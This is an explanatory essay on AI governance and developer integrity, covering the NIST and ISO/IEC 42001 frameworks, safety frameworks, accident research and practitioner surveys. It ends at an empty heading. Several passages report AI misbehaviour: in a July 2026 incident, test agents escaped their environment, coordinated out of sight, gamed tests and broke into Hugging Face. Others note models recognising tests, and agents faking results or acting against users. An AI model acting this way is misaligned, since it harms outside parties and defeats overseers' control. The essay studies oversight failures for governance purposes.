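# Responsible AI governance and the integrity of AI developers: what governance frameworks require in practice

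## What responsible AI governance and developer integrity mean

Responsible AI governance is the set of rules, roles, records and checks by which an organisation decides how it builds and releases artificial intelligence. It matters most for AI developers, the companies that train AI models, rather than the far larger number that only use them. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. Governments have so far left much of the work of controlling the risks to developers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated policies on severe risks during 2025. It found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. Controlling the risks therefore depends heavily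 on whether developers do what they have publicly said they will do.

### Safety, governance and integrity

Technical safety covers the methods engineers apply to a model and its surroundings: testing, training for good behaviour, filters, monitoring, and security against theft. Governance determines who must use those methods, on which models, and who can stop a release if the results are bad. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus is part of technical safety, while requiring that test before launch and deciding who can cancel the launch are part of governance.

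Organisational integrity is an organisation's practice of telling the truth about its conduct and keeping its commitments even when doing so is difficult or expensive. A company that keeps a promise to test while testing is quick and cheap has not shown much integrity. A commitment is a public statement of what a company will do, specific enough that one could tell whether the company did it. For example, "We test every model before release" is nearly specific enough, but "We take safety seriously" is not.

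Scholars of business ethics have not agreed on a definition of organisational integrity. Fürst (2025), in *Toward Strategically Managing for Organizational Integrity*, describes it as requiring three steps together. A company must commit itself to norms of its own, build them into its decision structures, and make sure its conduct reflects them. Scholars also disagree about whether the norms must be good. The philosopher Lynne McFall argued that nobody would credit even a consistent Nazi with integrity, while John Rawls treated integrity as morally neutral in itself, with its worth depending on the values it contains. Fürst sides with McFall and adds honesty, respect and obedience to the law to the definition.

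An AI developer can tell the truth and keep its promises and still be unsafe. For example, a company could announce that it will skip most safety tests and then do so, and its models may be dangerous. But because outsiders can rely on what the company says, they can see how weak its promises are and object.

Integrity also differs from legal compliance. Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School distinguished the two in a 1994 article, *Managing for Organizational Integrity*. Fürst credits Paine as the first in the business ethics literature to treat them as separate, though interdependent. A company with a compliance strategy starts from rules that mostly come from outside and tries to detect and prevent violations, using tools such as a code of conduct, a compliance officer and a training programme. A company with an integrity strategy starts from norms it sets for itself and aims to prevent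 ethical missteps as well as crimes. Fürst treats compliance as the minimum on which integrity builds. In a later book chapter, Paine holds that the distinction is still valid but less widely understood than it should be. Paine adds that integrity is ultimately a matter for corporate boards, because their ordinary decisions determine whether a company can operate with it.

A company can obey every rule and still mislead people. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities and publishes only the nine with reassuring results, in a country where no law requires it to publish any. The publication is accurate and breaks no rule, but readers come away with a false belief about the model.

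Fürst's own examples differ in that both companies broke rules. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, which killed 11 workers, BP used low-cost working methods against expert advice. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with devices that lowered emissions during inspections, a scandal that broke in 2015 and involved 11 million vehicles. Neither company's compliance system prevented the harm. Fürst, who helped to pilot an "integrity index" at Volkswagen, argues that robust organisational integrity could have. That may be right, but it is hard to test because much of the evidence that integrity was missing comes from the disaster itself.

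Good intentions are a poor substitute for responsible governance or developer integrity. Drawing on Paine's later work, Fürst traces few large corporate scandals to malice and most to ordinary management decisions about goals, budgets and rewards, made by people who did not notice the ethical question. A head of research may sincerely want safe models and still approve a schedule that leaves three days for testing. Outsiders also can't see intentions, though they can sometimes see schedules, budgets and test reports.

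### Five kinds of document

Outsiders who want to hold an AI developer accountable need a text to judge it against. There are five kinds: ethical principles, voluntary pledges, management standards, safety frameworks and laws. They differ mainly in who checks compliance and in the consequences of a breach. Ethical principles are general statements of values, such as fairness or human oversight. Voluntary pledges are promises that companies make to governments, often at a summit or public ceremony. Management standards are general rulebooks for organising AI work, from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A safety framework is a company's own published policy on severe risks, covering what it tests for, which results trigger which safeguards, and who decides.

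| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | The company, or a professional or international body | Usually nobody with a duty to do so | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| Voluntary pledge | Officials and companies together | Researchers and journalists, mostly from public material | Embarrassment; as a rule no legal penalty |
| Management standard | A standards body | For NIST's framework, nobody by default; for ISO's standard, a certification body that the company hires | Under ISO's standard, a demand for correction and at worst the loss of the certificate |
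| Safety framework | The company | Its own staff, and sometimes outside reviewers whom it invites | Criticism; in a few places, a possible fine |
| Law | Legislators, with regulators filling in detail | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

The rows overlap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that California can now fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, which makes a voluntary document partly enforceable, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. Fines do little to enforce commitments that vague.

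### The NIST framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers standing arrangements. The organisation records who is responsible for which risks, trains those people, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about development and deployment. Most users then move to "Map", in which staff describe what the system is for, who will use it and what harm it could do, in enough detail to support an initial decision on whether to proceed.

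Under "measure", NIST advises organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly during operation, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Staff should also document any risk that will not or cannot be measured. This is useful because readers of the records could otherwise mistake an untested risk for an absent one. Under "manage", the organisation uses what it has learned to prioritise the risks and respond to them. The response can range from recalibrating the system to withdrawing it.

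A company that claims to "follow the NIST framework" tells the public rather little about what it does. NIST states that the listed actions are not a checklist, and it lets organisations choose the categories that suit their needs and resources and set their own risk tolerance. It does not inspect the result. The framework is more useful as a list of questions, most of which a board or a journalist could put directly to a developer.

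Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is still current, although NIST has posted a notice on the framework's page that a revision is under way. NIST published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike the NIST framework, it contains requirements that a company can be certified as meeting. The requirements apply to a "management system", the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work.

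In outline, ISO (2023) requires an organisation to decide which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management must issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its risks against them, and consider the possible consequences for individuals and societies. It must then choose controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and compare them with a reference list in the standard. It may leave out listed controls if it justifies each exclusion in a statement of applicability. Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. The organisation must then carry out internal audits and management reviews.

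An outside body audits the AI management system in two stages before certifying it and then returns for periodic surveillance, as the certification company DQS describes in *ISO 42001 explained*. ISO (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. The certificate is therefore evidence that a competent outsider examined the company's arrangements and found that they met the standard.

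An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that any particular model is safe. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard deals primarily with organisational practices, whereas the EU's AI Act targets individual AI systems. The certificate also doesn't show that a company's criteria for acceptable risk are strict, because the company wrote them, so two developers could hold the same certificate while accepting very different levels of risk. And the auditor might not check a public promise that the company left out of its management system.

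A certificate may also cover only some of a company's services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A customer who knows only that AWS has the ISO certificate could easily assume that it covers everything AWS sells. Among frontier developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds a certificate from Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Before relying on any of these certificates, a buyer would want to see its scope and statement of applicability.

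The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is still current. In mid-2026, ISO's committee catalogue listed no revision, only an implementation guide still in development. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), dated 18 March 2026, is the European adoption of the 2023 edition.

### How a promise becomes conduct

Several steps connect a published promise to what a company does, and the promise can fail at any of them. The process can be divided into six steps: a commitment, a working rule that tells staff what to do, a decision under that rule, a record of the decision, a check by someone who did not make the decision, and a consequence if the check finds a fault. Fürst's three steps correspond roughly to the first three. The last three are needed because outsiders, and often the company's own board, cannot watch the decisions being made.

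A developer's commitment such as "We test every model before release" can leave a lot undefined. "Every model" may or may not include an update to an existing one. "Release" may leave out a preview for selected customers, or internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, often before the public does. "Test" could mean two weeks of specialists trying hard to get the model's help with a weapon, or an afternoon of automated quiz questions. The commitment also does not cover what happens if the model does badly, so the company could get an alarming result, launch anyway, and still have kept its word. Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps in real frameworks, where most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as significant as pausing development.

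Even if a promise is precisely worded, someone still has to write a working rule that specifies which tests to run, on which version of the model, how long before launch, and what result stops the launch. Otherwise, each team will act on its own reading of the promise. The rule can also have unintended gaps. It may cover the group that launches the chat product but not the group that sells software firms access to the same model. Or engineers might test a version from three weeks before launch and then continue training it, so the public receives a model that nobody tested.

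At the third link, a named person reads the test results and approves or refuses the launch. The developer's promise can conflict with its schedule at this point. If the testers report on Thursday evening, the launch is on Friday, and a rival is about to announce something similar, the manager may accept a partial result or grant a one-time exception without deciding to break the rule. Independent assessors of the kind NIST recommends can help, but only if someone who listens to them has the authority to delay the launch.

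Anyone who reviews a launch months later depends on the record of the model version, the tests and their results, the date, the name of the person who approved it, and any exceptions. ISO requires organisations to keep records of their risk assessments and the actions they take. These records become unreliable when staff write them from memory after the launch or leave out failed test runs. The developer also chooses which of this material to include in its system card, the report it publishes with a model on tests, risks and safeguards.

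Someone with no stake in the launch should do the check, such as an internal audit unit that reports to the board, an outside evaluator or a regulator. The check fails if the reviewer answers to the manager who approved the release, or sees only what that manager hands over. It can also fail if the reviewer asks too narrow a question, since confirming that a test took place on the right date reveals little about whether the test worked. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The paperwork could then be in order for a model whose dangers the tests had missed. Researchers who work only from published documents see even less. Stelling and colleagues note as a limitation of their own study that written commitments may not reflect actual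 practice.

If the reviewer finds that one model was released untested, some consequence should follow. The company might restrict the model until the tests are complete, publish a correction or cut the responsible manager's bonus, and where the law applies, a regulator might impose a fine. But by then the model may have been on sale for two months without visible harm, and many people inside the company will see no point in reopening the matter. Or the company might quietly change its promise to "we test major new models before release", which the next untested update would not break. Staff will notice either outcome, including the manager who handles the next late test report.

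## Why technical safety depends on the organisation that applies it

The manager's response to the late test report matters to public safety because a test result has no effect until somebody acts on it. The argument that safety depends on a developer's organisation as well as its engineering has four premises. First, tests produce evidence, but people decide what to do about it. Second, safeguards reduce risk only while a company pays for, applies and maintains them. Third, commercial pressure can distort the tests themselves. Fourth, people outside the company can see very little of this.

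Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

### Testing the premises

People make safety decisions, but a company can automate part of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of how the company's own models broke into another firm's systems, includes a plan for monitoring that would eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. People would still choose what counts as severe. Automation mostly moves the decision earlier, before anyone faces the pressure of an imminent launch, which is probably an improvement.

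The premise about safeguards is stronger for some than for others. A misuse filter, which blocks dangerous requests, uses computing power on every request and sometimes blocks honest customers, so somebody in the company will always have a reason to weaken it. Training a model to refuse such requests needs less upkeep, because the refusal behaviour is part of the model. But the company has to repeat the training for each new model and check that it worked.

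Commercial pressure sometimes favours safety. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't make things up, so a developer can earn money by fixing those faults. The incentive is weaker for rare disasters, where most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. A company under pressure can also get a reassuring test result without falsifying anything. It can shorten the testing period, put less effort into drawing out what the model can do, or wait until it has seen the score to decide what would count as worrying.

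Outsiders can test a model that is on sale and read its system card. They usually can't sit in on a launch decision, learn which warnings the developer's staff disregarded, or examine a model that only the staff use.

If the premises hold, good technique cannot guarantee safety by itself. It doesn't follow that governance matters more than engineering, because a company with scrupulous managers but no working tests could only guess whether its systems were safe.

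### What accident researchers found

The argument is older than modern AI. In January 1986, failed rubber seals in a booster rocket caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor treated a little more damage as acceptable each time a shuttle came back safely, following the official review process. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers reversed the advice after NASA challenged it.

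In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, operators and software each have to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident can happen when those controls fail, even if every component works as designed. On this view, a misuse filter is only one component, and its accuracy is weak evidence of whether the whole system is safe.

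Dan Hendrycks and colleagues brought this research to a wider AI audience with a chapter on organisational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argued that catastrophes happen even when competition is weak. Their examples include Chernobyl and the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. They also cited the 1986 Challenger disaster, because the space race had largely cooled by then. Challenger supports their argument less well than they suggest, because NASA was under heavy pressure to keep to its flight schedule, and that pressure plays a large part in Vaughan's account.

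The chapter also gives an example from AI, in which OpenAI researchers tidying up some code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to write uplifting text. The model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead, and the technical error continued until morning because nobody was monitoring the run overnight.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the Challenger disaster with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It concludes that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. If that is right, AI developers can't be judged reliably by their paperwork. However, all of the cases ended in disaster, so the comparison can't show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one.

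Research on "high-reliability organisations", which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI, is somewhat encouraging. These organisations sometimes keep a strong safety record with unreliable equipment because their staff know its weaknesses and manage them. Developers of AI models, whose equipment is also unreliable, might do the same. But the paper warns companies that rely on a safety culture: "Culture is not an operating system." A good culture makes it more acceptable for an engineer to object to a launch, but someone still has to raise the objection.

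### Better tests or better follow-through

How many dangerous models developers stop depends on both testing and follow-through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers build 100 dangerous models. Their tests detect 95, and they act on 80% of the resulting warnings by holding the model back until it is safe. This stops 95 × 0.80 = 76 dangerous models. Of the 24 that reach the public, the tests missed five, and developers released the other 19 despite a warning.

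If the developers improve their tests to catch 99 of 100 problems but still act on only 80% of warnings, they stop 79. Even perfect tests would let them stop only 80. If they instead keep the old tests, which catch 95, and act on 95% of warnings, they stop 90.

This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of better follow-through, because follow-through improves by 15 percentage points and the tests by only four. The gains per point are similar, with each extra point of detection stopping 0.8 more models and each extra point of follow-through stopping 0.95. Most of the difference arises because the tests had little room left to improve. When tests are weak, improving them can help more than improving follow-through. If tests catch 60 models and developers act on 95% of warnings, they stop 57. Perfect follow-through would stop only three more, while improving the tests to catch 80 would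 stop 19 more.

So the calculation supports working on whichever link is weaker, but nobody knows the rates for real developers. The detection rate is especially hard to estimate because nobody can count the dangers that every test missed, and it becomes harder to estimate as models get better at recognising tests.

### When a warning is expensive

The sum also depends on the two rates being independent, so that a company can improve its follow-through without affecting its tests. That is doubtful, because the more a company has promised to do about a bad result, the greater the burden a bad result places on it, and the more reason its staff have to avoid finding one.

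Anthropic ran into this problem with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version it replaced in February 2026, finding that a model had reached one of the higher capability thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, which could have misled people about the risk. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the change.

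Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, believed that declaring a model to be over a threshold for advanced weapons or the automation of AI research could do Anthropic great damage and bring the public little benefit, because competitors would carry on. He has described enormous pressure, as a result, to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of this pressure.

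This is one insider's testimony, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the new policy, so he had a reason to dwell on the faults of the old one. Still, employees don't often volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under this kind of strain. I expect the effect to be strongest for ambiguous results, where honest experts could disagree and the company can always choose the interpretation that requires less of it.

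Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a company acts on every warning, as it promised, but the consequences of a warning lead its staff to explain away borderline results, so that the tests now catch 75 dangerous models instead of 95. The company stops 75, one fewer than the company that ignored a fifth of its warnings. Yet its records look much better, because they show a response to all 75 warnings, while the other company's records show 19 models released despite warnings. An auditor who checked only whether each company had obeyed its own warnings would rank the two companies in the wrong order.

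Reducing the consequences of a warning has a drawback. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with getting many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on stronger protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and doubts that the company would have managed this without something like the policy. Serious consequences seem to have helped when staff could see how to meet the requirement, but to have distorted their judgement when they couldn't.

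The two rates can also interact through false alarms. A more sensitive test will flag more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and managers who have seen several false alarms may take the next warning less seriously.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models in an isolated test environment as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves. Without any human telling them to, the agents got out of the environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

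Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no sign of tampering with the public models on the company's site. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

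OpenAI had received several warnings by then. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the shorter account the company published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
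| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff blocked the routes they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

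The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these warnings.

Some of the failures were technical. The agents were trying to pass the test in ways its designers had not intended, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The test environment also depended on software with undiscovered flaws, which better management would not have revealed.

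Other failures were organisational, because OpenAI already had tools that would have helped and did not use them on these tests. It had switched off some safeguards for a sensible reason, which was to measure what the models could do at full strength. But it also did not monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests, though it was already doing so during many training runs and most internal coding work. Such monitoring need not weaken a model, so the wish for an accurate measurement doesn't explain why OpenAI left it out.

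OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. I would discount that somewhat, because the claim is about the system OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of studying this incident. It also assumes that whoever received the alert would have stopped the test, but on 27 June the on-call staff received one and let the test continue.

In terms of the invented sum, OpenAI's detection worked at least three times before the break-in, but its follow-through failed each time. The company has accepted part of this criticism. It is writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI conceded slightly more in its shorter account, where it wrote that early signals "should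 have" led to an earlier response, than in its technical report, where it wrote that they "could have".

Hugging Face's account contains the same mixture on a smaller scale. The company made a technical repair by closing the software flaws that had let the agents in. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

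Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period they would examine, which began on 26 June, and could remove non-public information from their report. They had access to more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But the May events and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit, and they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped to validate its main findings, but public knowledge of who at OpenAI ignored which warning still comes largely from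 the company itself.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The article also reported that OpenAI had paused some work and that state attorneys general were asking questions. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only the cases that came to METR's attention.

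### Good operations and unsolved alignment

Someone could accept all of this and still think it misses the main danger. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and nobody has solved it for systems much more capable than people. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's position amounts to an "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", in which competent work and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standard of good practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

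The objection is right that a company can act only on the dangers its tests detect. If future models could hide their intentions so well that tests caught only 10 of every 100 dangerous models, a company that acted on every warning would stop only those 10. Reporting lines and audits cannot replace tests that nobody has invented.

The organisation still matters if the techniques are inadequate, because the most useful thing a developer can do then is recognise this and stop. That takes an organisation able to accept unwelcome news about its own main product. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The disagreement is partly about whether a company could ever reach that conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that it could.

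### Competition and the "Race to the Top"

Competition could also make a company's character matter little. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and on the firms that supply its computing power, and they expect a return. If a company seems likely to shelve an expensive model on safety grounds, it will struggle to raise money for the next one, and a less careful rival will take its place. On this view, the companies left at the frontier will be those that put profit first, whatever they were like when they started, and they will keep their safety frameworks only until those become inconvenient. If this is right, it makes sense to put less effort into improving companies' policies and more into passing laws.

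*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a mathematical model of part of this reasoning, developed by three economists and political scientists. Firms in the model race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The central trade-off, UChicago Harris explains, is that a firm cannot spend on safety what it has already spent on moving faster. A model like this can show where certain incentives lead, but it doesn't measure how strongly they affect real companies.

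The trade-off is also not always so strict, because carelessness can cause delays as well as danger. Stopping one test on 27 June would probably have delayed OpenAI much less than the later pause of its largest planned training run. The competition argument is much stronger for precautions that take months or require giving up a market. In those cases, I think it is largely right that good character alone won't sustain the precautions for long.

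Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

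Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to behave better. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice as what attracted them because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

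The evidence for the "Race to the Top" is mostly Amodei's own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Companies plausibly copy practices that help them recruit, but recruits and customers can only reward what they can see. A job applicant who read OpenAI's published safety policies in late June 2026 could not have known that the on-call staff had just let a test continue after a security alert.

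## How ethical principles become daily work, and where they are lost

Researchers have studied the gap between published policy and daily work mostly in ordinary technology companies, whose policies concern fairness, privacy and transparency more often than catastrophic risk. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, counted more than 20 firms that had published principles or similar documents by 2019. Google promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias", and the consultancy Futurice made almost the same promise in similar words, but an engineer who agrees with that promise still doesn't know how to carry it out.

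### One product, six steps

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and one of its principles is that its AI should treat people fairly. To apply that principle to the product, the company needs a policy, an impact assessment, a named owner, a test, a launch review and monitoring after release.

Someone first has to write a policy that defines fairness for this kind of product. A usable policy might require the team to compare results for men and women, and for different age and ethnic groups, and forbid a launch if any gap between groups exceeds a stated size. A policy that only requires teams to "consider fairness" restates the principle without defining it.

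Before the engineers build anything, the team works out who could be harmed and how. The software learns from employers' past hiring decisions, so it may learn the prejudices behind them. It may also mark down people who took time off to raise children. Schiff and colleagues argue that an impact assessment has to measure such effects, partly by asking the people affected, and that some tools called impact assessments only try to predict them. The assessment is a formality if a product manager fills in the form after the design is settled, perhaps by copying the answers from the last product.

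Each problem on the resulting list needs an owner with enough time, money and authority to address it. The form has to name a specific person as the owner, rather than only "the product team".

The test is difficult because different measures of fairness can disagree. Say 200 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The software shortlists 60 men and 30 women, which is 30% of each group, so it looks fair on a measure that compares selection rates, often called disparate impact. But 54 of the shortlisted men are qualified and only 18 of the shortlisted women. A qualified man had a 54% chance of reaching the shortlist (54 of 100), and a qualified woman a 36% chance (18 of 50). The software does badly on a measure that compares those chances, known as equal opportunity. A team in a hurry can report only the first result, and may not realise that it has chosen one measure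 of fairness over another.

At the launch review, someone outside the team looks at the results and can refuse approval. If the results arrive late, this reviewer faces the same pressure as the manager with the late test report, and any problem in the results may end up on a list of things to fix after launch.

After hiring software is released, someone has to check that it still behaves as it did in testing, since a nursing home's applicants differ from a bank's. The employer holds the records of who applied and who got an interview, so the software company needs a contract that gives it access to them. Without that access, monitoring may only measure usage, such as how many customers logged in that week.

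### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Most of what researchers know about these steps comes from asking the people who carry them out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, in which researchers dealt directly with industry practitioners. The team found the studies by searching databases in computing and other fields and following citations in both directions. Two of the nine authors annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the findings into themes.

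Studies of AI practitioners show considerable progress. In studies from before 2023, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often lone enthusiasts or people reacting to a public scandal. In one study, informal fairness checks began as "water cooler conversations". Practitioners in later studies more often describe set procedures, dedicated jobs, and software toolkits that they have adapted to their own products. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards a person's performance targets.

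Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies, so part of the change may reflect who agreed to talk. An exception is a 2025 study by Vaast, who went back in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. The practitioners thought that people now took AI ethics more seriously. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence that products did.

In more than 120 of the 161 papers, practitioners lacked the knowledge or training for ethics work, and in more than 120 the company put other AI work first. In more than 100, the available guidance was too abstract to use. These are counts of papers rather than companies, and people employed to do ethics work may be the most likely to think their employer underfunds it. Still, the same obstacles recur across six years of studies by many research teams.

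The lack of knowledge is especially harmful at the testing step. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This would achieve little in the hiring example, because a career break or the name of a women's college can also indicate an applicant's sex.

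Ethics staff are also short of time. They often have to work within a product team's timetable and budget, and some told researchers that they could manage only superficial checks for bias. Start-ups find this even harder. Deng and colleagues report that even in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign it to anyone with the expertise to do it.

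The review has serious limits. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work, and only two used controlled experiments. So there is plenty of evidence about what practitioners say, but very little about whether any given practice makes a product fairer. The participants are also heavily American and European, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies with US participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Five of its authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field but also have a stake in it.

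The biggest limit for frontier developers is that most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as the hiring tool, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over, and they want researchers to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind directly. The finding about launch pressure probably carries over best, since that pressure depends more on deadlines and competition than on the type of model. The findings about missing expertise may carry over less well to companies that employ many safety researchers.

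### Strategies and controls at 3,000 companies

Interviews can't show how common any of this is. The largest attempt to measure this, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it.

| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
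| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Controls to reduce bias | 9% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

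The share of companies that follow a governance framework is often given as one in ten, as in the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a notice of the report's launch. The report itself mostly uses 13%. Even that may overstate the companies' commitment, because 53% of those that name a framework name the EU's AI Act, which is a law, and some of them may only be promising to obey it.

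Far fewer companies report working controls than report an AI strategy, but the real gap is probably smaller. A language model read the companies' public documents and recorded only what was stated explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. A company is likely to announce that its board oversees AI, because investors like to hear it, but has little reason to announce that it keeps an internal list of models. Some companies may also use so little AI that they hardly need such a list.

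Comparing only companies that already report on AI governance avoids part of this problem. Among companies with an AI strategy, about 27% also report following a framework. Among the 836 that report an impact assessment, 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight. The rest describe a way to find problems but not who would step in. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO caution that companies may do things they don't report.

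### Why the steps fail

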